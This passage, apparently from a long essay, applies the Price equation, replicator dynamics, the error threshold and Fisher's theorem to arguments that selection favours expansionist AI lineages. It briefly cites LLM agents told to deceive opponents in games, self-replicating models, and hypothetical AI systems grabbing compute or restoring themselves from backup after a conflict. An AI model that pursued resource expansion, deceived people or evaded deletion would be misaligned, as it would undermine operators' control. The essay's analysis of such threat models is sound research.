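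Gardner responded to the football comparison by arguing that a child learning the game may ask how a team wins, and "by scoring more goals than the other team" is exactly what she needs to know. On this view, the Price equation defines selection and was never meant as a forecast. Price had already said in 1972 that he intended his mathematics for deriving general relations and clarifying ideas "rather than for numerical calculation".

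Even as a definition, the Price equation can correct mistakes, such as the common view of natural selection as a struggle over scarce resources. Gardner notes that scarcity does not appear in the equation. Selection takes place whenever lineages grow at different rates, as A, B and C do, even if they all grow exponentially. So having plenty of chips for everyone would not refute a selection argument about AI.

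Gardner's main example is a long dispute about altruism. Some biologists held that costly help evolves because it benefits relatives, who tend to carry the same genes, and others that it evolves because groups with more helpers do better. Gardner says the equation largely settled the dispute, since both accounts come from splitting the same covariance in different ways. Van Veelen, García and colleagues tested the claimed equivalence on a simple model and found that it failed. They add that incorrect results derived with the equation can usually be repaired by stating the hidden assumptions or adding new ones. The equation is an identity, so it is always true, but it can make an argument look more complete than it is.

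Van Veelen says that the Price equation is an identity, not a definition of selection. His counterexample involves two versions of a stretch of DNA that does nothing, each carried at the start by half of a small population. By luck, carriers of one version will probably leave more offspring, so the covariance will be positive even though nothing has been selected. One answer, in Gardner's paper, is to define fitness as an expected value over everything that might have happened. This removes the luck, but nobody can determine an expected value from what actually happened alone, so anyone who uses this definition first needs a model of the probabilities.

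Frank, Gardner and van Veelen all agree that the Price equation predicts nothing on its own, so the two camps are closer on the question that matters for AI than their tone suggests.

### When the terms stand for causes

Okasha and Otsuka examined when the selection term can be read as the amount of change that selection caused, and the transmission term as the amount that retraining caused. They found that this reading requires assumptions that are not in the equation.

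The covariance in the Price equation measures association, so it doesn't show whether a trait causes growth. Philosophers of biology, following Sober, speak of selection *of* a trait when its carriers multiply faster for any reason, and of selection *for* a trait when the trait makes them multiply faster. Suppose that C grows quickly because it has a contract for very cheap electricity, and that it reinvests a lot in projects that come to nothing because it has money to spare. Every number in the table could be the same as before, including the covariance of 0.0244. But a law that capped reinvestment would slow C down only in the original story, where reinvestment caused its growth.

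The same mistake is possible with groups. Okasha and Otsuka use the biologist George Williams's example of deer. A herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow deer, but only because each fast deer does better. Likewise, a company that happens to own several fast-growing AI lineages will outgrow its competitors, and the covariance between companies' traits and their growth will be positive. That covariance does not show that anything about the company, rather than its models, caused the growth.

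A less familiar problem is that the contributions of selection and retraining need not add up to the total, even if any association counts as "selection". In the earlier example of A, B and C, suppose developers instead retrain only C's successors, which then reinvest 0.1 less. The average cut, weighted by starting shares, is still 0.02.

| Scenario | Change in average reinvestment |
|---|---|
| Unequal growth and retraining of C | −0.0045 |
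| Unequal growth, no retraining | +0.0197 |
| Equal growth, retraining of C | −0.0200 |

Comparing the first row with the second shows that retraining made a difference of −0.0242, and comparing the first with the third shows that selection made a difference of +0.0155. These add up to −0.0087, nearly twice the actual change, because the cut falls on the fastest-growing lineage. Growth then spreads the effect of the cut, and both comparisons include this joint effect. Okasha and Otsuka show that the two differences add up to the total only if fitness and the change in successors do not covary. An equal cut for every lineage meets this condition, but oversight that concentrates on the fastest-growing systems, which is surely what most people would want, does not.

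Lineages that die out cause a further problem. If a developer discontinues a model and it leaves no successors, nobody can observe how they would have differed from it. The Price equation is unaffected, because it multiplies the missing value by a fitness of zero. But to work out what would have happened without selection, one has to guess what those successors would have been like. Price set the difference between parents and their missing offspring to zero, which amounts to assuming perfect copying. Okasha and Otsuka think this is implausible for organisms, and it seems no more plausible for AI models.

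### A family of equations, all of them true

Plot each lineage's growth factor against its trait and draw the best-fitting straight line, meaning the one that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The slope of that line, *β*, equals Cov(*w*, *z*)/Var(*z*). The selection term can therefore be written as

*β*Var(*z*)/*w̄*

Gardner sees in this Darwin's basic argument that selection acts when there is variation and the variation is associated with fitness. This part of the equation also best supports Hendrycks's remark that the Price equation formally justifies the conditions for natural selection. If either the variation or its association with fitness is zero, the selection term is zero. Whether both are above zero for expansionist AI is an empirical question.

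The product of slope and variance gives the exact selection term however badly a straight line fits the relationship between fitness and the trait. Gardner rightly corrects people who think otherwise. But when the line fits badly, the slope is hard to interpret.

Van Veelen approaches this in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) by constructing what he calls the Generalized Price equation. Choose any statistical model of fitness that includes a constant and a term proportional to the trait. It may also include the square of the trait, its cube, or anything else. Fit it by least squares, and replace each individual's actual fitness with the fitted value. The covariance with the trait stays exactly the same, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every variable in the model. With a squared term included, the covariance becomes

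Cov(*w*, *z*) = *β*₁Var(*z*) + *β*₂Cov(*z*, *z*²)

There is a different Price equation for each model, and all of them are identities. The usual version corresponds to a straight-line model.

Van Veelen demonstrated the consequences with artificial data. His population had 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and offspring were exact copies. The expected number of offspring was 1 + *z* in one run and 1 + *z*² in the other, so the true linear coefficient in the second run was zero. He then fitted both versions of the equation to both sets of offspring.

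| True relation | Version fitted | Linear coefficient (true value) | Squared coefficient (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + *z* | Straight line | 0.982 (1) | none |
| 1 + *z* | With square | 0.998 (1) | −0.016 (0) |
| 1 + *z*² | With square | 0.040 (0) | 0.944 (1) |
| 1 + *z*² | Straight line | 0.984 (0) | none |

In the last row, the fitted coefficient is 0.984 although the true linear effect is zero, and the equation still balances perfectly. The coefficient alone cannot distinguish this population from the one in the first row. Leaving out a squared term that was needed gave a number that corresponds to no part of the process that produced the data, while including an unneeded one did almost no harm.

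One can work out where the 0.984 comes from. Apart from random noise, the slope of the straight line is

*β*₁ + *β*₂ × Cov(*z*, *z*²)/Var(*z*)

In van Veelen's population the last ratio is 1, so the slope is near 1. If the parents' traits had been spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the ratio and the slope would both have been 0.5, even though the trait affected fitness exactly as before. The slope therefore depends on both how the trait affects fitness and which parents were present. Price had complained to Hamilton about much the same problem.

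Van Veelen calls a drifting slope a symptom of misspecification, meaning that the wrong model was fitted, and thinks biologists are wrong to call it dynamic insufficiency. The distinction is useful. In the comparison of three lineages with two, the straight line was exactly right, with a slope of 1 in every period, but information about the rest of the population was missing. In the artificial data, the information was complete but the model was wrong.

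One reviewer objected that the first step in van Veelen's construction, which replaces fitness with fitted fitness, is not really more general than Price's original. Van Veelen conceded this but kept the name because he had no better one. Another reviewer dismissed the project because the existing result is already exact. Van Veelen replied, rightly it seems, that every equation in the family is exact, so exactness is no reason to prefer the linear one. His own test is whether the coefficients stay the same as the population changes. Forecasters should want this too, because a coefficient that will change by next year is no use for predicting next year.

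### Selection for expansion

Suppose someone measures how much several AI lineages reinvest and how fast they grow, finds a positive covariance, and concludes that there is selection for expansion. The covariance establishes that unequal growth pushed average reinvestment up during the period measured. But the conclusion also suggests that this push will continue, which the covariance does not establish.

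Here is a case in which it does not. Let A and B grow by factors of 1.1 and 1.5, and C by only 1.3, because C spends so much on expansion that it neglects the users who pay for it. With the original shares, the covariance is +0.0176 and the slope is 0.72. If these growth factors stay fixed and successors copy perfectly, average reinvestment rises from 0.24 to 0.314 over eleven periods. The covariance then turns negative, and the average falls back towards 0.3 as B takes over. No lineage changes its behaviour. The average rises at first mainly because A, which reinvests very little, loses share to both B and C. Once A has nearly gone, the average falls because C, which reinvests the most, keeps losing share to B, as it has from the start.

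A curve would have given a better answer than a straight line. The formula *w* = 0.675 + 5*z* − 7.5*z*² matches all three growth factors with coefficients that never change, and it peaks when a lineage reinvests a third of its resources. But a formula of this form can be fitted exactly to any three lineages with different traits, so three are too few to show that this one is right. They would also be too few to confirm a straight line if chance had affected their growth.

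The problem remains even though the three lineages are the entire population. Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, gives the example of two individuals, one of which has a gene and two offspring while the other has neither. The slope of 2 correctly describes this population, but no one would conclude that the gene adds two offspring. He compares it to a disease so rare that a country has recorded only a handful of cases. Doctors may know about every past patient and still have little idea of the next one's chances. The same problem arises in a market with a few large AI developers, even if we observe all of them.

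Better evidence would come from changing how much a lineage reinvests, while keeping its electricity contract, staff and customers the same, and seeing whether its growth changes. Even that would measure the effect of reinvestment only in the population at the time. For example, a lineage that grows quickly by buying up spare chips may have none left to buy once most of its rivals do the same.

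## What does the replicator equation predict?

The Price equation can be used to make predictions once it is combined with a rule for how fast each type of lineage grows. If copying is also perfect, the result is the replicator equation, which, unlike the Price equation, can make false predictions. The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it in 1983.

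### From growth rates to shares

Suppose that a type of AI lineage grows exponentially at rate *r*, so that *n* units of compute gain *rn* units per period, with continuous compounding. Its share *x* is *n* divided by the total compute of all types. That total grows at the average rate *r̄*, weighted by share. A fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, so

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*r* − *r̄*)

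This is the replicator equation. A type gains share while it grows faster than average and loses share while it grows more slowly.

The same result follows from the Price equation, a connection that Karen Page and Martin Nowak set out in 2002. Take as the trait simply belonging to a given type, and score it 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The population's average trait is then the type's share, *x*. The covariance of this score with fitness is *x*(*w* − *w̄*), and with perfect copying the transmission term is zero, so

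Δ*x* = *x*(*w* − *w̄*)/*w̄*

Over a very short interval *h*, the growth factor *w* is 1 + *rh*. Dividing both sides by *h* and letting *h* shrink to zero turns this into the replicator equation.

So far this only describes how the shares changed, because it holds whatever the growth factors were. It becomes a prediction when someone specifies how each type's growth rate depends on the current shares.

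Tracking the mean of a numerical trait leads to an endless chain of averages, each depending on the next. Tracking the share of each type avoids this. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* points out that with two types, the share of one determines the share of the other, so the mean describes the whole population. With more types, each type needs its own equation.

### If growth rates never change

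The three invented lineages A, B and C start with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all compute and grow at fixed rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Periods elapsed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 10 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

The share of C, the most expansionist lineage, passes 99 per cent after about 25 periods. (If growth compounds only once a period, with factors of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, this takes 35 periods.) B's share rises to 32 per cent in the first two or three periods and then falls, because C's growth raises the average growth rate above B's.

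Only differences between growth rates affect the types' shares. A chip shortage that lowered all three rates by 0.1 would stop A from growing but leave every figure in the table unchanged. Larger differences make shares change faster. When two types compete, the faster-growing one needs 46 periods to go from 1 to 99 per cent if its rate is higher by 0.2, and 919 periods if its rate is higher by 0.01.

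This is the selection argument in its simplest form, and its conclusion must follow from its assumptions. The weak point is the assumption that growth rates stay fixed. By the time C reaches 99 per cent, total compute has grown about 54,000-fold. Something would surely slow that growth, and the forecast holds only if all three lineages slow about equally. If the largest lineage slows most, C may stop well short of taking over.

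### If growth depends on the competition

Under frequency dependence, a type's growth rate depends on how common it and the other types are. The standard way to model this is a table of payoffs. Write *a*ᵢⱼ for what a member of type *i* earns when it meets a member of type *j*. If members meet at random, type *i* earns on average

*r*ᵢ = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all types *j*. This average takes the place of the fixed growth rate in the replicator equation.

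The replicator equation can apply even without reproduction. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* also interprets it as a model of people imitating successful strategies and as a limiting case of reinforcement learning. When a firm replaces its own AI system with a competitor's more profitable one, the more profitable system's share grows, just as it would through reproduction.

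Two general theorems describe what happens next. The first concerns strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more in every possible mix of the population. If the alternative is a single strategy, its lead never falls below some fixed margin, so the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the alternative's shrinks at least exponentially and the dominated strategy dies out. The alternative can also be a blend of strategies. For example, a generalist might always earn less than the average of two specialists, even though neither specialist always beats it. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) states the theorem for both cases and for repeated rounds of elimination, provided that every strategy is present at the start.

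The theorem shows that restrained AI lineages must disappear only if expansion has a higher payoff in every population mix, including one where nearly all lineages expand. The outcome also depends on how successful strategies spread. A strategy dominated by a single other strategy dies out under any form of imitation in which strategies with higher payoffs always grow proportionally faster, but one dominated only by a blend of strategies can survive under many such rules. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that it can survive under nearly every rule in which the net flow of imitators is not simply proportional to the difference in payoffs.

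The other theorem is that every stable rest point of the replicator equation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no type, present or absent, would have higher fitness than the types already there. If an absent type would have above-average fitness, a few members introduced into the population would multiply and move it away from the rest point, so the rest point would not be stable.

Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are unstable, and some rest points are not Nash equilibria. For example, a population with only one type never changes under the equation, however badly that type would do against a newcomer, because a type with no members cannot grow. This result therefore limits which states can be stable, but it does not show that a population will reach one of them.

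### Hawks and Doves

Hawk-Dove is a simple game in which aggression is beneficial only when it isn't too common. It grew out of work that the biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1973 with George Price, who derived the Price equation. Two contestants compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight for it, and Doves back down from a Hawk but split the prize with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other loses 5 from injury, so each has an expected payoff of (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5.

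| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | −1.5 | 2 |
| A Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

If *h* is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3.5*h* on average and a Dove earns 1 − *h*. The replicator equation becomes

d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(1 − 2.5*h*)

When Hawks make up less than 40 per cent of the population, they do better than Doves and spread. At 40 per cent, the last factor is zero and the two do equally well. Above 40 per cent, Hawks meet each other so often that Doves do better. From any mix that contains both, the population moves to 40 per cent Hawks and stays there.

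For AI lineages, the prize might be a block of computing capacity that two of them want, and the injury might be wasted compute, a lawsuit or a forced shutdown. In general, the share of Hawks settles at the prize divided by the cost of injury. With a prize of 2, lowering the cost from 5 to 2.5 would raise that share from 40 to 80 per cent, and at a cost of 2 or less, Hawks would take over. The cost might be very low for a system that could restore itself from a backup after losing a fight, but it would be high for one whose operator permanently deleted it after a conflict. The prediction depends heavily on this cost, but the Hawk-Dove model takes it as an input and so cannot show which case is more realistic.

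### Two outcomes, or none

In Hawk-Dove each type does better when rare. If each type instead does better when common, whichever starts with a large enough share takes over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found an example of this with three types of agent, all running on the language model Kimi-K2. They told one type to maximise its score, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the third to deceive where useful. The agents wrote programs to play on their behalf, and could read an opponent's previous program before writing the next. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured each type's average score against each of the others and put these averages into the replicator equation.

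In the first of two games, players collect coins on a grid and can take coins meant for the opponent, which lowers the opponent's score. The plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the second game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix decided the outcome. The two cases used the same model and instructions and differed only in the game. The payoffs are averages over ten rounds in which the agents kept rewriting their programs, so the forecast treats some behaviour as fixed when it was still changing.

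Some populations never settle. Suppose a population contains three kinds of trading program, each of which exploits one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the product of the three shares stays constant. Starting from 50, 30 and 20 per cent, each kind's share swings between about 18 and 52 per cent forever. Someone who watched only part of a cycle would find strong selection for whichever kind was rising at the time.

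Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general rule that the population spirals in towards a steady mix if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts. If a loss subtracts more, the swings grow, and each kind in turn comes close to taking over and then close to vanishing. A Nash equilibrium with all three kinds present exists in every case, but the population approaches it only when a win adds more than a loss subtracts.

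Simulations with four types also show chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting shares grow until long-range forecasts are useless. So a model can be dynamically sufficient, meaning that its present state determines its future, and still be unpredictable in practice. Replacing the replicator equation with another rule would not guarantee an equilibrium either. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* cites results suggesting that no rule of adjustment reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

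### If copies lose the trait

So far we have assumed that successors copy their predecessors perfectly. Now suppose that an expansionist type grows by a factor of 1.5 per period and everything else by 1.1. At the end of each period, each system's successor replaces it. An expansionist's successor keeps the trait with probability *q* and otherwise joins the rest. The successors of other systems never become expansionists.

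If expansionists start a period with share *x*, then growth brings them to 1.5*x* and everything else to 1.1(1 − *x*), for a total of 1.1 + 0.4*x*. Only a fraction *q* of the expansionists' successors keep the trait, so the new share is

*x*′ = 1.5*qx*/(1.1 + 0.4*x*)

The share stops changing when 1.5*q* = 1.1 + 0.4*x*, which gives

*x* = (1.5*q* − 1.1)/0.4

| Fidelity *q* | Final share of expansionists |
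|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 96.25% |
| 0.9 | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 6.25% |
| 0.733 or less | 0% |

At a fidelity of 0.9, meaning one copy in ten fails, the expansionists' share levels off well short of a takeover. At that share, the two terms of the Price equation cancel, because faster growth adds 6.9 percentage points each period and faulty copying removes the same amount.

Expansionists die out if fidelity *q* is below 1.1/1.5, or about 0.733, even though they grow faster than everyone else. Only successors that inherit the trait add to the expansionist population, so 1.5*q* has to exceed 1.1. A smaller growth advantage requires more faithful copying. If expansionists grew by a factor of 1.11 and others by 1.10, fidelity would have to be above 0.99. In this model, developers could therefore counteract selection for expansion without slowing anyone's growth if they reliably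 removed the trait from enough successors.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found this limit, which biologists call the error threshold, in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have preserved information. In his simplest case, a single "master" sequence copies itself faster than all others, which copy at one common rate. According to *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, the master disappears once its copying accuracy falls to one divided by its superiority, meaning its replication rate relative to the others'. The expansionists' superiority is 1.5/1.1, so the two formulas are the same.

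Eigen was mainly concerned with how long a sequence could be. A sequence of *n* symbols survives copying intact only if every symbol does, so the chance of a perfect copy is the chance of copying one symbol correctly, raised to the power *n*. According to *Quasispecies and recombination*, molecules that copy themselves without enzymes are unlikely to get more than 99 per cent of symbols right, which limits them to about 100 symbols, far too few to encode an enzyme that would improve the copying. The same arithmetic applies to any trait that needs many parts to work together. If expansion depended on *n* separate dispositions, each with a 99 per cent chance of surviving retraining, the expansionists above could have at most 30.

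The formula assumes an infinite population, but it is a good guide for finite ones. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) applies it to a population of evolving programs. Once the error rate drops below the threshold, the expected time before the best type dies out rises by several orders of magnitude.

A more doubtful assumption for AI is that the trait never reappears. A long molecule is very unlikely to mutate into one particular sequence, but an AI system may have many ways to become expansionist. If 1 per cent of the other systems' successors turn expansionist each period, expansionists settle at about 11 per cent of the population even at a fidelity of 0.7, which is below the threshold. When errors are common, a slower-growing type whose faulty copies still do well can also beat a faster one, an effect biologists call survival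 of the flattest.

### Where fidelity comes from

Fidelity depends on how an AI system produces successors. Hintze (2026) tested several methods in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. A model that copies its own weight file makes a perfect copy, so its copies don't vary and selection cannot act among them. Hintze also built tiny models that wrote out a program for training their successors, and the successors learned to write out the same program. Mistakes in writing out the program became heritable mutations.

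In one experiment, a population of 100 such models began with an ancestor that made an exact copy of its program only 5.5 per cent of the time. Each model had a fixed amount of computing, so using less for training left more for offspring. After 16 generations the average fidelity was 92 per cent, mostly because two mutations made the models learn their programs better. Fidelity can therefore evolve, and an analyst who measures *q* once and treats it as constant may be badly wrong a few generations later.

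An earlier run shows the danger of defining fitness with a growth-rate formula that favors something other than leaving working descendants. Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its successors took 99 of the 100 places as parent, and the population died out in the next generation.

### A general equation for imperfect copying

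The replicator-mutator equation extends the two-type calculation to any number of types. Write *q*ⱼᵢ for the probability that a successor of type *j* belongs to type *i*. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σ *x*ⱼ*r*ⱼ*q*ⱼᵢ − *x*ᵢ*r̄*

The sum counts faithful copies of type *i* and unfaithful copies of other types that turn out as type *i*. With perfect copying, only type *i*'s own contribution remains, and the equation reduces to the replicator equation.

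*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) proves that a population approaches the same mix of types, whatever the starting shares, if growth rates and copying probabilities are fixed, growth rates are positive, and every type can eventually give rise to every other. All types are present in that mix, so no type takes over entirely.

The fastest-growing type also doesn't have to be the most common. In Farzulla's example, 1 per cent of all successors belong to one type and 99 per cent to another, regardless of what their predecessors were. The first type stays at 1 per cent however fast it grows. The same would happen if an AI developer retrained every successor so that 99 per cent were unexpansionist, whatever they descended from. Farzulla shows that shares follow growth rates if every type has the same chance of a copying error and errors produce all types equally often. Retraining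 aimed at a particular trait breaks that condition.

When there is also random variation, the population may never settle into a fixed mix. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who chose a model and gave it general instructions, then tended to copy users whose assistants earned more. With occasional mutations, no approach took over permanently, and the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix.

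### What the modeller has to supply

The list of types, the payoffs and the copying rule come from outside the equation. Farzulla adds that the modeller must say whether the environment stays fixed, changes on a known schedule or responds to the population, and must justify ignoring chance. For AI lineages, the environment would include electricity prices and the law.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the types are ways for people to use AI, not AI systems. People in the model either avoid AI, use it as a "complement" that advises them, or use it as a "substitute" that does most of the work. Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person. AI reduces the average learning error but also makes results more alike, so fewer people surpass that person. In one comparison, complement use cut the error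 by 20 per cent and the spread of results by 5 per cent, while substitute use cut both by half.

Zhong and colleagues simulated a round of learning many times for each mix of the three strategies and used the average resulting skill as the payoffs in the replicator equation. Every path led to a population in which everyone used AI as a substitute.

The model's assumptions nearly determine this outcome without the replicator equation. Because everyone learns from the same person, that person's skill adds the same amount to every payoff and so does not affect the shares. Payoff differences come only from each strategy's average error and spread, which do not depend on how many people use it. With the reductions above, a short calculation from the learning formula shows that substitute users earn more than complement users whenever the baseline error is greater than about 0.87 times the baseline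 spread. Complement use is then strictly dominated and must die out. If the error were smaller, complement use would win. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong quantitative validation, so the error and spread of real learning remain to be measured.

The result also depends on who meets whom. A further simulation divided 1,000 people into three groups and kept 85 per cent of encounters inside the group. Complement use became dominant, because groups that preserved more variety eventually produced better people to learn from. Without group boundaries, substitute use won again. The replicator analysis could not have shown the advantage of variety, since it tracked only the shares of the three strategies and started every mix from the same initial skills. To include that advantage, the modeller would also have to track the skill each group has built up.

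## Does Fisher's fundamental theorem show that selection increases fitness?

The replicator equation describes which types gain share but does not determine whether the population as a whole does better, since a type can take over while everyone, including its own members, grows more slowly than before. Fisher's fundamental theorem appears to rule this out. In 1930 Fisher wrote that the "rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time" equals "its genetic variance in fitness at that time". By "organism" he meant a whole species or population. Genetic variance is, roughly, the part of the variation in fitness that offspring inherit. A variance is never negative, so it seems that fitness can never fall.

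Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy never decreases. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) accepts the comparison and urges biologists to treat the theorem as the central result of their field. Mathematical population geneticists have mostly been less enthusiastic, at first because they thought the theorem was false and later because they saw no use for it. If the theorem did show that selection always increases fitness, selection arguments about AI could conclude that populations will grow ever faster.

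### When mean fitness does rise

For about forty years, biologists took the theorem to describe the total change in a population's mean fitness. Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape whose height is mean fitness, and cited Fisher's theorem for how fast selection pushes a population uphill. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) recounts that Fisher objected strongly, saying he had never written about mean fitness in this way.

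Wright's reading is correct in one special case, when every lineage has a fixed growth rate and copies itself perfectly. A lineage with share *x* and growth rate *r* then gains share at the rate *x*(*r* − *r̄*), by the replicator equation. Multiplying each lineage's gain by its growth rate and adding up gives the rate at which the mean changes:

d*r̄*/d*t* = Σ *xr*(*r* − *r̄*) = Var(*r*)

If growth compounds once per period, one has to divide the variance by the mean:

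Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄*

The invented lineages A, B and C have growth factors of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5. Their mean fitness rises from 1.24 to about 1.26. The increase is 0.0197, the same as the rise in average reinvestment worked out earlier.

Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, conclude that Fisher's statement is wrong for growth factors, because it omits the division by mean fitness, but right for continuous growth rates, which he was using. They also show how to forecast mean fitness in later periods using averages weighted by the starting shares. Mean fitness in the second period is the average squared growth factor divided by the average growth factor, in the third it is the average cube divided by the average square, and so on. For A, B and C together, this gives 1.240, 1.260 and 1.280 in successive periods. Mean fitness approaches 1.5 as C takes over,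 and then stops rising because no variance is left.

### How it can fall

In the Hawk-Dove game described earlier, a population with a share *h* of Hawks has an average payoff of 1 − 2.5*h*². The average is 1 when all are Doves and 0.6 at the stable mix of 40 per cent Hawks. If payoffs are growth rates, a few Hawks introduced among Doves will spread through selection alone and cut the average growth rate by 40 per cent. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, cites a 1967 model in which frequency dependence takes the population to a stable state that minimizes fitness.

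Faulty copying can also lower mean fitness. In the earlier example, expansionists grow by a factor of 1.5 per period, everything else grows by a factor of 1.1, and one expansionist successor in ten loses the trait. A population that starts out entirely expansionist has a mean fitness of 1.5, but it settles at 62.5 per cent expansionists and a mean fitness of 1.35. At that point, selection still adds 0.028 to mean fitness every period, and copying errors remove the same amount. Ahmed and colleagues derive a rule for harmful mutations that gives the same mean fitness. Under their rule, mean fitness settles at the fitness of the best type multiplied by the probability of escaping a harmful mutation, which here is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. They checked the rule in a simulation with mutation rates taken from influenza, where the best type had a fitness of 1 and the probability was 0.8, and mean fitness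 averaged 0.800.

The remaining problem comes from interaction between genes. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a gene variant, like the one behind sickle-cell anaemia, helps people who inherit it from one parent and harms those who inherit it from both. People with no copy have a fitness of 1, those with one copy 1.2, and those with two copies 0.01. If everyone starts with one copy and mates at random, a quarter of their children have no copy, half have one and a quarter have two, so mean fitness falls from 1.2 to 0.85 in one generation. Selection then raises it to about 1.03, at which point the variant makes up 14 per cent of all copies of the gene.

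In that example, mating lowered mean fitness, while selection tended to raise it. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which selection itself lowers mean fitness. Birch explains that selection favours a gene if its present carriers do well, but their offspring inherit it in new combinations, where it may do harm. The same difficulty would arise for AI systems if developers built successors by combining parts of several systems.

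### An exact theorem about part of the change

Price worked out in 1972 what Fisher had actually proved, and in 1989 the mathematician Warren Ewens brought Price's interpretation to the attention of other population geneticists. On their account, the theorem is exact but covers only part of the change in mean fitness.

To isolate that part, Fisher assigned each gene an average effect. Informally, this is how much fitness would change on average if randomly chosen individuals each got an extra copy of the gene. Formally, the average effects are the numbers that give the best least-squares prediction of fitness when added up over the genes each individual carries. The variance of these predictions is the genetic variance in Fisher's theorem.

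Write *b* for a gene's average effect, *p* for its frequency, and a prime for the next generation. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, obtains Fisher's split from the ordinary rule for a change in a product:

Δ*w̄* = Σ *b*Δ*p* + Σ *p*′Δ*b*

The first sum is the change that would have occurred if gene frequencies had changed but the genes' average effects had not. The theorem equates only this sum with the genetic variance in fitness (divided by mean fitness if time is counted in generations). The second sum is the change due to shifts in the average effects. Fisher called these shifts changes in the environment, and counted the rest of the population's genes as part of a gene's environment.

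A numerical example that Grafen takes from Ewens and Sabin Lessard shows how far Fisher's part can differ from the total change in mean fitness. Three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the population. Mean fitness rises by 0.0074 in the first generation if individuals mate at random, and by 0.0220 if each fertilises itself. Fisher's part is 0.0114 in both cases. The theorem's proof needs no assumption about who mates with whom or how genes interact, but it does exclude mutation and genes that bias their own transmission. Ewens has suggested that the theorem's real content is that Fisher's part is the part of the change that one can calculate without knowing how individuals mate.

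### Crowding among the three lineages

Copying lineages need no genetics, so the split is easier to see. Suppose that whenever any lineage expands, it makes growth harder for all of them by bidding up the price of chips and electricity. Let each lineage's fitness be

*w* = 1 + *z* − 2*z̄*

where *z* is again the share reinvested and *z̄* its average, which starts at 0.24. Successors copy their predecessors perfectly.

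| Lineage | Reinvests | Share before | Fitness before | Share after | Fitness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 0.62 | 40.8% | 0.556 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0.82 | 32.4% | 0.756 |
| C | 50% | 20% | 1.02 | 26.8% | 0.956 |
| Mean | | | 0.760 | | 0.728 |

Fisher attributes to selection the change in mean fitness that occurs when the lineages' shares change but their fitnesses stay the same. With the new shares and old fitnesses, the mean is 0.792, which is 0.0321 higher than before. This increase equals the variance in fitness, 0.0244, divided by the original mean of 0.760, as the theorem requires. But average reinvestment has also risen by 0.0321, and the fitness rule subtracts twice average reinvestment from every lineage's fitness. This worsening of the environment lowers each lineage's fitness by 0.0642, so mean fitness falls overall from 0.760 to 0.728.

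C's fitness exceeds A's by 0.4 in every possible mix, so A must die out, and B must too. Once C, the expansionist, has everything, its fitness is 0.5 and total compute halves every period. Fisher's term is positive throughout this decline because C always has higher fitness than whatever remains of the others. A population consisting only of A, the most restrained type, would have had a fitness of 0.9 and shrunk by only 10% per period.

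Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, defends the theorem with a very similar case, in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, selfishness spreads, and everyone ends up worse off. A population of selfless individuals would have higher mean fitness, yet the population moves towards selfishness. Gardner argues that individual advantage therefore shows where evolution is heading, while a formula for the total change would not. He is right about direction, but the covariance between fitness and reinvestment already shows that C is gaining on the rest, and predicting how the population will fare requires the term that Fisher set aside.

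### Does the partial result matter?

Price was disappointed with the theorem, and Grafen quotes two of his complaints. The first is that Fisher counted interactions between genes as "environment". The second is that the theorem measures fitness by a standard that keeps shifting, so fitness always tends to increase and yet stays close to zero, where zero in Fisher's continuous measure means a population of constant size. Price had hoped for a theorem about an increase measured against a fixed standard.

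In reply to the first complaint, Grafen argues that any measure of natural selection's effect should be zero when all individuals have equal fitness, because no selection is then occurring. If the numbers 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in the three-genotype example were heights, and everyone had equal fitness, random mating would still lower the average height by 0.004 in the first generation. Fisher's measure correctly excludes this change because selection did not cause it.

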